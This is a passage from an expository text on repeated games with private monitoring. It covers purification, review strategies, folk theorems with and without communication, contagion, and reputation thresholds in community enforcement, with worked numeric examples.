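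The usual defence of randomised strategies is purification, an argument that goes back to John Harsanyi (1973). If Ann's payoffs vary slightly from day to day for reasons only she knows, she may coast when she is tired and work hard otherwise. Her behaviour looks random to Ben, although she nearly always strictly prefers one action to the other.

This defence works well for uncertain first moves, because a player is indifferent only in the first period and strictly prefers to follow the rule in every later one. Bhaskar and Obara cite a result by Bhaskar that the same behaviour can be a strict equilibrium when payoffs are random and private. Players then base their first move on their private payoffs and ignore those payoffs afterwards.

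In a belief-free equilibrium, purification has to work in every period. Under the two-state rule, Ann faces the same choice between two equally good actions after a good signal as after a bad one. If tiredness breaks the tie, she will coast equally often in both cases, and Ben's conduct will no longer influence hers. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008) found that when actions are perfectly observed, belief-free rules with one period of memory generally can't be purified by other rules with one period of memory. Rules that always leave some chance of either action can be purified if players may use the whole past. Pęski's theorem excludes such long memory, so players who sort the past into a few categories can't rely on this solution.

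The probabilities must also match the players' patience exactly. If Ben uses β = 0.098 but Ann's δ is 0.95, she strictly prefers to cooperate whenever he is cooperating. Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues show in *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* that with independent private signals, no cooperative equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma holds for every high discount factor.

### Signals that are almost public

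Players can sustain cooperation without randomising if their signals nearly always agree. George Mailath and Stephen Morris studied such signals in 2002 and 2006, starting from an equilibrium for public signals in which every player strictly prefers to follow the rule. This equilibrium survives when players sometimes read the signal differently, as long as each player remains nearly certain, after every possible history, that the others are in the same state, for instance that they too are punishing. Because each player strictly prefers to follow the rule, a small doubt about the others' state does not change the player's best choice.

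Rules that look back over a fixed number of periods meet this condition. Suppose both partners read the firm's monthly result from a report, and each misreads it once in a thousand months. If their rule depends only on the last five results, they disagree about what to do only if one of them has misread one of those five, and any error drops out of the rule after five months. When Ann reads a bad result after both worked hard, the chance that Ben read a good one is still only about 1 percent.

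Under grim trigger an error affects play permanently, and later results can turn a small doubt into near certainty. Suppose the result is good with probability 0.1 if only one partner coasts, and 0.01 if both do. Ann reads a bad result and starts to coast, thinking there is a 1 percent chance that Ben missed it and is still working hard. If she then reads a good result, that chance rises to 8 percent, since good results are much more likely if he is still working. After two good results it is 45 percent, and after three it is 88 percent. She would now do better to resume working, which grim trigger forbids. If misreadings were rarer, changing her mind would take a longer run of good results, but such a run could still occur. Grim trigger can therefore fail however close the signals are to being public. It survives in other cases, such as when, with one partner coasting, good results are no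 more likely if the other is still working.

Even a one-month punishment can have this problem. After an unbroken run of bad results, the partners can tell whether this month is for punishing or cooperating only if they remember when the run began. If one partner misread a result, the two may punish in alternate months, which produces a long run of bad results. After a long enough run, Ann would suspect that they were punishing in different months and would coast in a month when the rule required her to work.

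### Review phases with private signals

Players who use belief-free rules that react to one signal at a time lose εg/(π − ε) to noise, however patient they are. In the running example, the loss is 7.5 percent. Hitoshi Matsushima (2004) reduced it by combining these rules with long reviews like Radner's. *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2011) describes the mechanism.

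At the start of each review, Ben chooses between a generous plan and a harsh one. The two are equally good for him whatever he has seen before, so the equilibrium is belief-free at these dates. During the review he counts good signals about Ann. The further the count falls short of a target, the more likely he is to choose the harsh plan next time.

Ben sets the target slightly above what an honest partner achieves on average. In the running example, Ann produces an average of 90 good signals per 100 periods if she always cooperates, and the target could be 92. For every signal she falls short, Ben lowers her expected future payoff by 0.75. A single defection reduces her good signals by 0.8 on average and her expected future payoff by 0.6, which cancels the gain from defecting. (This ignores discounting within the review.) Honest play falls short by an average of 2 signals per 100, so the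 loss is 1.5 percent. With a target of 100 it would be 7.5 percent, the same as if Ben reacted to each signal separately.

Ann loses her incentive to cooperate only if she passes the target, because further good signals then no longer benefit her. In a review of 2,000 periods, the target is three standard deviations above the honest average, so she passes it about once in 700 reviews. If the signals are independent, she can't infer from her own signals what Ben has seen, so she never learns that she has passed the target and keeps cooperating to the end.

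The players must be patient. Ben can impose the penalties only by changing what happens after the review, so there must be little discounting over 2,000 periods. Even at δ = 0.9999, a payoff 2,000 periods away has a weight of only 0.82.

Matsushima proves a folk theorem for the two-player prisoner's dilemma with independent signals, however inaccurate they are, so the two business partners can get arbitrarily close to 1 each if they are patient enough. Yamamoto's (2012) *Characterizing Belief-Free Review-Strategy Equilibrium Payoffs under Conditional Independence* extends the folk theorem to prisoner's dilemmas with any number of players and shows that the results still hold when the signals change slightly.

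Johannes Hörner and Wojciech Olszewski used phases differently and went beyond the prisoner's dilemma to general games, with signals that are almost perfect (2006) or almost public (2009). With such signals, players can be fairly sure that the others have seen the same thing. The players use the start of each phase to coordinate on who is being generous and who is being harsh, and the phase is long enough to punish anyone who deviates within it.

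### Sugaya's folk theorem

Neither approach covered signals that are both inaccurate and correlated. Kandori had called the general case "one of the best known long-standing open questions in economic theory".

Sugaya explains the difficulty by comparing a review to a year. Ann's and Ben's signals are correlated, so by November Ann may infer from hers that Ben has already counted more than enough good ones. She then wants to coast for the rest of the year. Sugaya argues that no nearly efficient penalty scheme can prevent this after every history, so the equilibrium must let players stop cooperating at some point. But if Ann's coasting depends on what she thinks Ben has counted, Ben can learn about her signals by watching for it. He then has reason to adjust his behaviour to what he learns, Ann has reason to anticipate this, and so on without end.

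The proof breaks this chain by dividing the review into several rounds, with each player keeping to one action throughout a round. The proof is easiest to follow if we assume the players have a slightly unreliable messaging device between rounds. After each round, Ben tells Ann whether his count is too high for her cooperation to matter in the next one.

Ann usually ignores this message, because a whole round of signals gives her better evidence than the device does. She follows it when her own signals suggest that Ben's count is unusually high, and occasionally at random. If Ben's later behaviour seems inconsistent with what she believed, she blames an error in the messages, so she has no reason to revise her view of his count and the chain of inferences stops.

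These steps produce only an approximate equilibrium. At the end of the review, the players report what they have seen, and small adjustments to future payoffs make each earlier choice exactly optimal. Truthful reporting is also optimal, because each player's penalty depends on how poorly their report predicts the other's observations.

The final step replaces the messaging device with the players' own actions. For example, a player can send a message by cooperating or defecting over an agreed number of periods. Since each player sees the other's actions only through noisy signals, they can never be sure that a message arrived correctly, and much of the proof deals with this. The result therefore needs neither talk nor a public lottery, unlike earlier folk theorems in which the players exchange public messages.

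The 2011 theorem concerns games with any number of players and finitely many actions and signals. For almost every signal distribution, and any payoffs in the interior of the feasible and individually rational set, there is a critical discount factor below 1 above which a sequential equilibrium gives exactly those payoffs. "Almost every" excludes only exceptional distributions, in which probabilities coincide in special ways. The theorem has two further conditions:

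- The set of feasible and individually rational payoffs must have as many dimensions as there are players, so that the players can reward and punish each person separately.
- Each player must have at least twice as many possible signals as the total number of actions, counted over all players.

The second condition requires eight signals in a two-player prisoner's dilemma, although Sugaya notes that the proof for two players needs only six. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the running example, where a partner hears only good or bad reports and so has two signals. The partners have to rely on Matsushima's result, which requires independent signals. The journal version, Sugaya (2022), states the theorem for two players with large enough sets of possible signals.

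### From existence to a usable rule

The theorem guarantees that a critical discount factor exists but does not give its value, so two partners with δ = 0.9 can't use it to determine whether they are patient enough. The construction suggests that they are not. Sugaya sets the length of each round to the square root of 1/(1 − δ), which is about three periods at δ = 0.9 and ten at δ = 0.99. Rounds of 1,000 periods, long enough for counts to be reliable, require a δ of 0.999999. Other equilibria might need less patience, but the proof does not cover them. Iwasaki and colleagues do not use the general theorem in their own work because its strategies are "excessively complicated" and need almost complete patience.

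The theorem also doesn't select a threshold or a punishment length. Its review lengths, targets and penalties are chosen to make a proof work for nearly every game, and different payoffs require different plans. Whether three complaints in ten months should lead to five months of coasting still has to be checked for the payoffs and signals at hand. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) show that patience and signals together limit how strong incentives can be, so patience can't be judged separately from the signals.

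A computer can check whether a simple rule is an equilibrium. *Automated Equilibrium Analysis of Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, by Joe, Iwasaki and colleagues, does this for rules with a few states, using methods for decision-making under uncertainty. Their search found a rule they call k-period mutual punishment, which is an equilibrium for some parameter values. Under this rule, a player cooperates at first, defects after a bad signal, and returns to cooperation after k bad signals in a row. The player returns to cooperation then because the bad signals suggest that the other player is punishing too, so both are likely to stop at about the same time.

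This rule has a definite threshold and no randomisation. By Matsushima's theorem, it can't work for the partners in the running example, whose signals are independent, unless they are exactly indifferent. To use such a rule, partners need correlated signals, so that a complaint about one makes a complaint about the other more likely.

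## What does an explicit warning add?

Ann's problem is that only she knows what she has heard. The obvious remedy is to tell Ben about a complaint before acting on it. Sending such a message doesn't directly affect payoffs and nobody can verify it, so theorists call it cheap talk. It can still change how the two behave, because both know what she said and can act on it together.

### What a warning repairs

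Suppose each partner coasts for three months after a bad signal. In month 1 both work hard, but Ann hears an unfounded complaint about Ben, so she coasts in months 2 to 4. Ben doesn't know that they are in dispute. He works hard in month 2, probably hears a complaint about Ann, and coasts in months 3 to 5. When Ann returns to work in month 5, Ben is still coasting, so she probably hears another complaint and coasts for three more months. Ben returns in month 6, while Ann is coasting, and the same thing probably happens to him.

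One false alarm has started a cycle in which each partner works one month in four, but never in the same month as the other. Each earns 0.25 per month on average, and only a misleading good signal can end the cycle. If Ann had announced the complaint at the end of month 1, both would have coasted in months 2 to 4 and returned to work together in month 5.

In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Matsushima and Kandori (1998) describe the same confusion among firms that may be secretly cutting prices. They construct equilibria in which the firms voluntarily report what they have seen, which supports the common view that cartels need to communicate.

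### Why tell the truth?

If the partners can talk, Ann has the same problem with complaining that she had with punishing. Suppose both partners coast for a month whenever either announces a complaint. Ann would lose a month of cooperation by complaining and gain nothing, so she keeps quiet and cooperation breaks down as before. Compte (1998), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, describes a general obstacle of this kind, in which players are reluctant to report because the sanction would also hurt them.

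If a complaint instead obliges Ben to pay Ann 0.75, she will announce one every month, whether or not she has heard any. Meaningless talk is also always an equilibrium, because if Ben expects Ann's reports to be meaningless, he has no reason to respond to them, and she has no reason to make them accurate.

The solution in both 1998 papers is to keep players' reports from affecting their own future payoffs. This is easiest with three players. Suppose a third partner, Cara, joins the firm, and each partner now hears separate complaints about the other two, with the usual error rates. The partners agree on three payments:

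- If Cara reports a complaint about Ben, Ben pays Ann 0.75.
- If Ann reports a complaint about Cara, Cara pays Ben 0.75.
- If Ben reports a complaint about Ann, Ann pays Cara 0.75.

As with public ratings, these payments remove the gain from coasting, and false alarms cost the partners nothing overall. Nobody gains by lying, since each report moves money only between the other two. But Cara also has no reason to refuse if Ann offers her a share of the payments in return for false reports about Ben.

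The theorems use changes in future play instead of money. Obara (2005) explains in *Folk Theorem with Communication* that Matsushima and Kandori require the remaining players' signals to be able to distinguish one player's deviation from another's. Compte requires two separate groups of monitors for each player. With at least three players, Compte obtains a folk theorem for payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium.

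### Waiting before reporting

Even without Cara, Ann's report can lower Ben's future payoff and leave her own unchanged. Nobody receives what Ben loses, so noise again reduces the total payoff. If Ann reports every month, Ben loses the same 7.5 percent to noise as before.

Compte's remedy is to report less often, as the accountant did. Suppose Ann keeps her complaints to herself for T months and then announces them all (T is now the time between reports, not the length of a punishment). Ben's future payoff falls by x only if she heard a complaint in every one of those months. If he coasts once, at the start, this matters only if all the other months bring false alarms, so deterring him requires

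(1 − δ)g ≤ δᵀεᵀ⁻¹(π − ε)x.

With the smallest x that satisfies this, Ben's average payoff is

v = 1 − [εg/(π − ε)] × (1 − δ)/(1 − δᵀ).

For very patient players, the last fraction is close to 1/T, so the loss is about 0.075/T. The loss falls as T grows because one threat at the end deters coasting in all T months. Obara derives a limit on the loss that shrinks in the same way.

The threat also has to be feasible. Ben can't lose more than the whole value of the relationship, so x can't exceed v.

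| Months between reports | Payoff if very patient | Smallest δ at which the threat is large enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.925 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 0.963 | 0.897 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.988 |
| 4 | 0.981 | 0.9987 |

At δ = 0.9 the partners can again wait two months but not three. Each additional month makes a single defection ten times less likely to matter, so they have to be roughly ten times as patient. A milder trigger avoids the need for this extra patience but doesn't raise their payoffs. For example, if Ben suffers after two complaints in three months, the rule deters coasting at δ = 0.9, but he earns 0.957, less than the 0.961 he gets when Ann reports every two months.

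Reporting therefore puts its own limits on the length of the warning window. A short window loses more cooperation to false alarms, and a long one needs a punishment larger than the relationship can supply. The window must meet these limits, and the partners must also be willing to carry out a punishment that hurts Ben and leaves Ann's payoff unchanged. Compte shows that two very patient players can almost always come close to an efficient outcome, but does not show that they can obtain the full range of payoffs available to three players.

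### Guessing what the other will report

While Ann waits to report, Ben must not learn what she has heard. Compte ensures this by assuming independent signals. If the signals are correlated, Ben can use his own to estimate whether he is still in danger.

In the earlier example of mild correlation, both partners get a wrong signal 2 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. When both work hard and Ben hears nothing bad about Ann, the chance that she heard a complaint about him falls from 10 percent to 8.9 percent. This hardly matters for one month. But over ten months, a run of good signals about Ann cuts the chance that she heard complaints about Ben in all of the first nine to about a third of what it would otherwise be, so the threat must be almost three times as large to stop him from coasting in the tenth.

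The larger threat also increases the loss from false alarms. Even for very patient partners, the loss is now at least about 2.1 percent, which it reaches with eight or nine months between reports. It then rises, and at fifty months it would be almost half. Obara points out that even slight correlation can make the method fail, because a folk theorem needs the time between reports to grow without limit.

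Obara solves this problem by marking each month good or bad through a public lottery whose odds depend on everyone's reports. The odds are set so that a player who works and reports truthfully faces the same chance of a bad mark whatever they have seen, and so learns nothing about that chance from their own signals. If a player shirks or lies, their reports fit the others' less well and a bad mark becomes more likely.

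This requires signals that are rich enough or correlated in the right way. In the published version, *Folk theorem with communication*, Obara (2009) states that the condition holds for almost all signal distributions with more than two players, and for some two-player games. In the 2005 version's two-player example, both players get a noisy reading of the same hidden condition, and a player who cooperates gets a more accurate reading.

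### Comparing reports to detect defection

In the cases so far, talking only let one partner share evidence with the other. When the signals are like those in Obara's example, it can also produce evidence that neither partner had before. Awaya and Krishna (2019), in *Communication and cooperation in repeated games*, identify two conditions under which talking lets players sustain cooperation that they couldn't sustain in silence: each player's own signal is a poor guide to the other's conduct, and the players' signals agree more often when both cooperate.

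Their simplest example corresponds to g = l = 0.5 on the scale used here. Suppose demand for the firm's services is strong or weak each month, with equal probability. A partner who works hard gets a reading of demand that is 99 percent accurate, while a partner who coasts gets a random reading. Either way, each partner's reading is "strong" half the time, so Ann learns nothing from her own reading about whether Ben worked. But their readings agree about 98 percent of the time if both worked, and only half the time otherwise.

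If the partners can't talk, nothing Ben does affects what Ann sees, so she can't make her behaviour depend on his. Both coast forever, however patient they are. If they can talk, they can announce their readings simultaneously every month, work as long as the readings match, and coast forever after the first mismatch.

At δ = 0.9 this gives each of them about 0.85. If Ann coasts once, the announced readings will differ with probability one half whatever she says, and her payoff falls to 0.53. If she works but lies about her reading, she raises the chance of a mismatch from 2 percent to 98 percent. The announcements must be simultaneous; otherwise the second speaker could coast and then repeat what the first said.

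A mismatch works like a public bad signal with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent and a detection rate of 50 percent, so the earlier formula for public signals applies. A milder punishment would raise the payoff to about 0.98. *Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) uses the same idea in a model where signals can arrive at any moment. In that model, with g = 1 and disagreements ten times as frequent after a defection, the payoff approaches 0.889 as players become able to change their actions more often, while mutual defection is the only equilibrium without communication.

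Awaya and Krishna also derive a general upper limit on payoffs when players cannot communicate. They consider a player who defects in every period. If defecting in one period changes the probability of what the others see by at most η, then defecting for t periods changes the probabilities of their histories by at most tη. When η is small, the others are slow to respond, and impatient players can profit from defecting in the meantime.

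In an example with δ = 0.8 and η = 0.02, silent players can earn at most 0.38, while players who talk can earn 0.94. At δ = 0.95, the upper limit for silent players is above 1, so it no longer rules out full cooperation. This is consistent with Sugaya's folk theorem without talk, which applies when players are patient enough given their signals.

Real people may not exploit such correlation in the way the theory suggests. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment with public signals in which many subjects responded to mismatches but cooperation did not increase.

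### Reports that can't be trusted

Comparing reports doesn't help if a player can defect and then imitate an honest report. Awaya and Krishna show this by reversing the correlation, so that the signals agree closely only when both players defect and are unrelated otherwise. Ann can then defect, toss a coin and announce the result. Her announcement will match Ben's half the time, as it would if she had cooperated and told the truth. Since no test of the reports can detect her defection, cooperation is impossible with or without communication.

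Even when signals agree more under cooperation, a badly designed test can encourage lies. In another of Awaya and Krishna's examples, readings are low, middle or high, and middle readings are rare. A player with a middle reading knows that the other player has a middle reading with probability 1/5, and a low or a high one with probability 2/5 each. If the players punish every mismatch, she is safer reporting "low" than telling the truth, even after cooperating.

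Awaya and Krishna replace the matching test with a score that gives partial credit for near misses. When errors are rare, the probability that cooperation continues is close to 1 if the reports match, 3/4 if they are one step apart and 0 if one is low and the other high. A player with a middle reading now has a 0.80 chance of continued cooperation after reporting it truthfully, compared with 0.55 after reporting "low". The score also makes cooperation less fragile when there are many possible readings, since small disagreements only slightly raise the chance of punishment.

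### What two players can achieve by talking

When there are only two players, no third party's reports can settle a dispute. *The Nash-Threats Folk Theorem with Communication and Approximate Common Knowledge* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2007) proves a folk theorem for this case when the players' information is almost public. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012) allows much noisier and less similar signals. Apart from technical conditions, it requires only that each player's actions produce statistically distinguishable signals for at least one other player.

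Two possible signals are therefore enough in the prisoner's dilemma, while Sugaya's 2011 theorem without communication requires eight. The running example qualifies, even if its signals are correlated. The theorem with communication covers payoffs above those of a one-shot equilibrium and, like the 2011 theorem, gives no threshold for how patient the players must be.

Sugaya divides play into long rounds, and before each one the players announce what they will do in it. If Ann's announcement is wrong given what Ben has counted, Ben changes his plan so that it is best for her to do what she announced, but he also lowers her later payoff. She therefore tries to announce correctly and then does what she announced. If the two send messages that are very unlikely to occur together, neither can prove which of them lied, so both defect for a long time.

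### A positive reason to report truthfully

When players' reports don't affect their own payoffs, they have no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. *Uniformly Strict Equilibrium for Repeated Games with Private Monitoring and Communication* (McLean, Obara and Postlewaite, 2024) instead requires that, after every public history, changing an action, or changing a message in a way that would affect future play, must lower the player's payoff by at least a fixed amount.

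The demand example meets this standard. While the partners are cooperating, Ann loses the equivalent of about seven months of mutual cooperation if she lies and about three if she coasts. Once they are punishing, she loses 0.5 if she works hard alone. She loses at least 0.5 by any departure that matters, so a small private inconvenience won't change her choice.

McLean and colleagues prove a folk theorem under this stricter requirement, with weaker conditions on signals than Matsushima and Kandori's. In some games, however, the requirement reduces the range of payoffs, because players can hold someone to the minimax payoff only if that person would lose at least the required amount by changing action during the punishment. The prisoner's dilemma meets this condition for any required amount up to l, since a player who cooperates while the other defects loses l.

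When signals are independent, players cannot have a strict incentive to report them honestly. In the running example, whether or not Ann hears a complaint, she learns nothing about what Ben has heard, so she expects any given message to have the same consequences in both cases. If she strictly preferred to announce a complaint after hearing one, she would also prefer to announce one after hearing none. She can be willing to tell the truth in both cases only if she is indifferent, and then even the slight awkwardness of complaining to a partner would keep her silent.

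## How does a reputation threshold work when partners change?

Ann and Ben could punish each other because they would meet again. If Ann instead deals with a different stranger every month, a stranger she cheats can't withdraw cooperation later. Any punishment has to come from people she has not cheated. They need a reason to punish her, and there must be either a record of what she did or a chain of events that brings the consequences back to her.

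### Punishment that spreads without records

Kandori (1992) and Ellison (1994) showed that a group can cooperate even if its members know nothing about a stranger's past. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, and from then on defects against everyone. A single defection spreads through the group because each victim defects against later partners, who then do the same. Before long, the player who started it meets only defectors.

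Camera and Gioffré (2022), in *Cooperation in indefinitely repeated helping games*, describe two limits that this rule places on patience in the prisoner's dilemma. Players must be patient enough not to start an outbreak of defection, but not so patient that, after seeing a defection, they would rather keep cooperating to slow its spread.

Camera and Gioffré prove that the same rule works in helping games. In each period, players are paired at random, and one member of each pair, also chosen at random, can help the other. Only the two members of a pair see what happens between them. In one of their examples, the helper loses 6 points and the recipient gains 12. Suppose there are four players and Ann refuses to help Ben, so both are now defectors. In the next period they meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise each meets a cooperator and has an even chance of being the one who can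 help. A defector who can help refuses, and the cooperator who is refused becomes a defector too. After that period there are still two defectors with probability 1/2, three with probability 1/3 and four with probability 1/6.

At δ = 0.93, refusing would save Ann 6 points but lose her about 31 in discounted future payoffs, so she helps. The smallest δ that sustains full cooperation is about 0.81 for four players, 0.87 for eight and 0.92 for 32. In this example δ has no upper limit, because slowing an outbreak is never worth giving up 6 points.

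Ben is willing to punish here, although Ann was not willing to punish him after a complaint she knew was noise. Ben saw the refusal itself, so he knows that an outbreak has begun and that his help can only delay it.

### Does private monitoring leave only defection?

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a study of AI agents that gossip, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) state a proposition that seems to contradict this. They conclude that in their repeated donation game, also a helping game, the unique equilibrium is for everyone to refuse in every period if only the two members of a pair see the donor's action.

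Their proof gives two reasons why a refusal can't affect the donor's future. The donor and the recipient never meet again, and everybody else reacts only to public information. The first assumption prevents the recipient from retaliating directly, but not from refusing to help others. The second rules that out too, but it doesn't follow from private monitoring. The recipient has private information about the refusal and could act on it, as Ben does in Camera and Gioffré's equilibrium.

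The models also differ in group size. In a finite group, some pair must eventually meet again if the game never ends, so a permanent ban on second meetings needs infinitely many players. Contagion does fail with a continuum of players, the usual model of a very large population, because the chance of meeting a former partner, or anyone that partner has met or will meet, is zero (Pei 2024, *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*). The proposition therefore holds for very large populations with random matching, but not for private monitoring in general. For example, with four players and a cost of half the benefit, as above, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 0.81.

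### Why one mistake can end cooperation for all

Camera and Gioffré's players never make mistakes. Suppose instead that a group of 32 has 16 helpers in every period, and each accidentally fails to help 1 percent of the time. The first accident then happens after about seven periods on average. By Camera and Gioffré's calculations, practically nobody is still cooperating 15 periods later, and nothing in the rule restores cooperation.

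Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, address this problem in a model with a continuum of players. Each player survives to the next period with probability γ, which acts as the discount factor, and newcomers replace those who leave. If both partners cooperate, their joint project succeeds with probability p, and otherwise it fails. Partners see each other's past successes and failures, so this version of contagion does need records.

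Newcomers start as cooperators. Cooperators cooperate with each other, and everyone defects in a match that includes a defector. After a failure, a public lottery makes a cooperator a permanent defector with probability φ. Defection is contagious because a cooperator who meets a defector is certain to fail, and so risks becoming a defector through no fault of their own.

The best φ is the smallest one that deters defection. Let μ be the share of cooperators. Partners cooperate in a share μ² of matches, so a newcomer can expect an average payoff of μ². Defecting on a cooperator gains g now and makes failure more likely by p, so it does not pay if

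γpφμ² ≥ (1 − γ)g.

For μ to stay constant, the cooperators who turn into defectors must balance the defectors whom newcomers replace:

γφμ(1 − pμ) = (1 − γ)(1 − μ).

With the smallest φ that deters defection, the two conditions combine into μ² − (1 + g)μ + g/p = 0. Its larger solution is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √[((1 + g)/2)² − g/p],

and the average payoff is μ². The square root exists only if p is at least 4g/(1 + g)². With more noise than that, or with g above 1, there is no cooperation.

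Tolerating most failures greatly increases cooperation. With g = 0.3, p = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, φ is about 0.04, so a cooperator becomes a defector after about one failure in 24. About 95 percent of players are cooperators, and the average payoff is 0.90. If every failure turned a cooperator into a defector, only 11 percent of players would be cooperators and the average payoff would be about 0.01. Good standing would then be worth too little for anyone to cooperate to keep it.

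### Why low-stakes relationships do better

Fudenberg and Wolitzky compare this with two partners who stay together. Those partners can earn 1 − g(1 − p)/p, which is the earlier formula for public signals with a detection rate of 1.

| Gain from defecting, g | Fixed partners, p = 0.9 | Changing partners, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.989 | 0.975 |
| 0.3 | 0.967 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.694 |
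| 0.6 | 0.933 | 0 |

The running example, with g = 0.6, supports no cooperation at this noise level. Cooperation becomes possible when the failure rate falls to 6.25 percent, and at 5 percent the average payoff is about 0.80.

Noise hurts fixed partners only when it affects their own project. In a community, it also hurts everyone who later meets the people it has harmed, and a larger g requires a harsher response to each failure, which harms more people. Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that the community's payoff is always lower than that of fixed partners and falls faster as noise or g increases.

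A community is therefore worth having only if it offers something else, such as partners with specialised skills. If this makes every payoff 5 percent larger, the community comes out ahead at g = 0.1, with 1.024 against 0.989, but falls behind at g = 0.3, with 0.945 against 0.967. If the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits as the stakes rise, communities have their advantage in low-stakes dealings such as advice and job recommendations. Fudenberg and Wolitzky call this faster growth a standard assumption but know of no direct evidence for it.

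The comparison also assumes that two partners never settle for mutual defection when both would gain from cooperating and could trust each other to do so. Without this restriction, a different rule can match the fixed partners' payoff when g is small enough. Under that rule, cooperators cooperate even with defectors, and only pairs of defectors defect. But two defectors would both do better by agreeing to cooperate, and if they did, nobody would have a reason to avoid becoming a defector.

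Letting players refuse a match is a more practical improvement. If a refusal gives both players a payoff of zero and doesn't count as a failure, meeting a defector no longer damages a cooperator's record. For very long-lived players, this raises the community's payoff to the square of the fixed partners' payoff. In the running example, the community's payoff rises from 0 to 0.87.

### A threshold on recorded defections

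Fudenberg and Wolitzky's records contain the outcome of each match, which depends on both partners. Many real records describe only one person's conduct, as when a buyer rates a seller without knowing whom the seller dealt with before. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) studies what a threshold on such a record can achieve.

Each player has a count of recorded defections that partners can see. Every defection raises the count, and cooperating raises it by mistake with probability ε. A player is in good standing while the count is below K. Two players in good standing cooperate, and in every other match both defect. Bad standing is permanent. K is the threshold k from the earlier rules, with a window that lasts the player's whole life.

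The record doesn't show why a player defected. A player in good standing is supposed to defect when matched with a partner in bad standing, and this raises the player's defection count just as cheating an honest partner would. Because the penalty is the same in both cases, a player will cooperate with good partners and defect on bad ones only if cooperating reduces the player's immediate payoff by less with good partners. The reduction is g against a cooperator and l against a defector, so g must be smaller than l.

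The running example fails this test because g and l are equal, as they are in any donation game where giving always lowers the giver's payoff by the same amount. Clark and colleagues contrast their rule with image scoring, an older model in which people help those with good records regardless of their own records. An image scorer gains nothing by choosing whom to help, so image scoring depends on the same indifference as the belief-free equilibria.

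### How many people keep a good record?

The *Supplementary Information for Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* derives the shares from births, deaths and recording errors. Let μ be the share of players in good standing. The count of a player in good standing stays the same only if the partner is also in good standing and no error occurs, which has probability (1 − ε)μ. Otherwise it rises by one. The probability that the player survives to see the next increase is

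β = γ(1 − (1 − ε)μ) / (1 − γ(1 − ε)μ).

This probability is the same at every count below K. The share of players with count k is therefore (1 − β)βᵏ, and adding up the counts from 0 to K − 1 gives

μ = 1 − βᴷ.

Since β depends on μ, the equation can have several solutions. A player with count k can expect an average payoff of (1 − βᴷ⁻ᵏ)μ, which falls as the count approaches the threshold.

Two kinds of player are the most tempted to break the rule. Newcomers, who are furthest from the threshold, have the least to fear from cheating a cooperator. They are honest if

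(1 − ε)(1 − μ)μ / (1 − (1 − ε)μ) > g.

Players with a count of K − 1 have the opposite temptation. If they meet someone in bad standing, the rule tells them to defect and lose their own good standing. They could cooperate instead, accept the loss l and probably keep it. They follow the rule if

γ(1 − ε)μ < l/(1 + l).

As lives become long and errors rare, the two conditions approach g < μ < l/(1 + l), where μ is the share of players in good standing. Some cooperation is then possible if g < l/(1 + l), but none if g is larger. The share in good standing can get arbitrarily close to l/(1 + l) but can't exceed it. With l = 2.5, this bound is 71 percent, and near it both players are in good standing, and so cooperate, in about half of all matches. Clark and colleagues show that no other rule does better in this limit if bad standing is permanent and players cooperate exactly when both are in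 good standing.

### When K is too low or too high

Clark and colleagues calculate steady states for γ = 0.8 (an average life of five periods) and ε = 0.02. The next table adds K = 3 and applies the two tests with g = 0.5 and l = 2.5.

| K | Share in good standing | Newcomer's loss from cheating (must exceed 0.5) | Gain from sparing a bad partner at count K − 1 (must be below 2.5) | Equilibrium? |
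|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.8% | 0.24 | 0.24 | no |
| 2 | 64.7% | 0.61 | 1.03 | yes |
| 2 | 91.8% | 0.73 | 2.57 | no |
| 2 | 98.6% | 0.41 | 3.40 | no |
| 3 | 99.96% | 0.02 | 3.62 | no |

With K = 1, a single error or a single meeting with someone in bad standing puts a player in bad standing for life. Three quarters of the population are in bad standing, so a good record brings little cooperation and isn't worth protecting. With K = 3, almost everyone is in good standing, and a newcomer can cheat once with practically no risk of reaching the threshold.

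There are three steady states when K = 2, and only the least cooperative is an equilibrium. In the middle one, good standing is so valuable that players at the threshold would rather let a bad partner exploit them than lose that standing. A large enough l would make them willing to punish, and at l = 3 the middle state is also an equilibrium. Compte and Postlewaite's lower bound has the same cause, since players punish only if being exploited hurts them enough.

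Whether the rule works also depends on the population's history. Suppose everyone follows the rule with K = 2. If everyone starts with a clean record, the share in good standing settles at 98.6 percent, where the threshold is too weak a deterrent and newcomers do better by cheating. If everyone starts in bad standing, the share settles at 64.7 percent, where the rule is workable.

A threshold that works for short lives can be much too strict for long ones. If the average life rises from five periods to 20, K = 2 leaves only 11 percent in good standing, because errors and bad partners have more time to add to the count. K = 7 leaves 49 percent, below the 52 percent newcomers need to see before they will be honest. K = 8 leaves almost everybody in good standing, which is too many, so no whole number works in this case. Clark and colleagues prove that the gaps between neighbouring values of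 K stop mattering when lives are long enough and errors rare enough.

### Better records and better rules

More elaborate rules can sustain cooperation under weaker payoff conditions. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) allows records that also show the order of a player's actions. It considers only equilibria in which every player strictly prefers to follow the rule and no pair settles for mutual defection when both could do better. When players live long and there is little noise, cooperation in these equilibria can come close to 100 percent if g < l and either g < 1 or l > g + g². Otherwise, nobody cooperates in them. At g = 0.5, cooperation requires l above 1 under the simple threshold, but only l above 0.5 under these rules.

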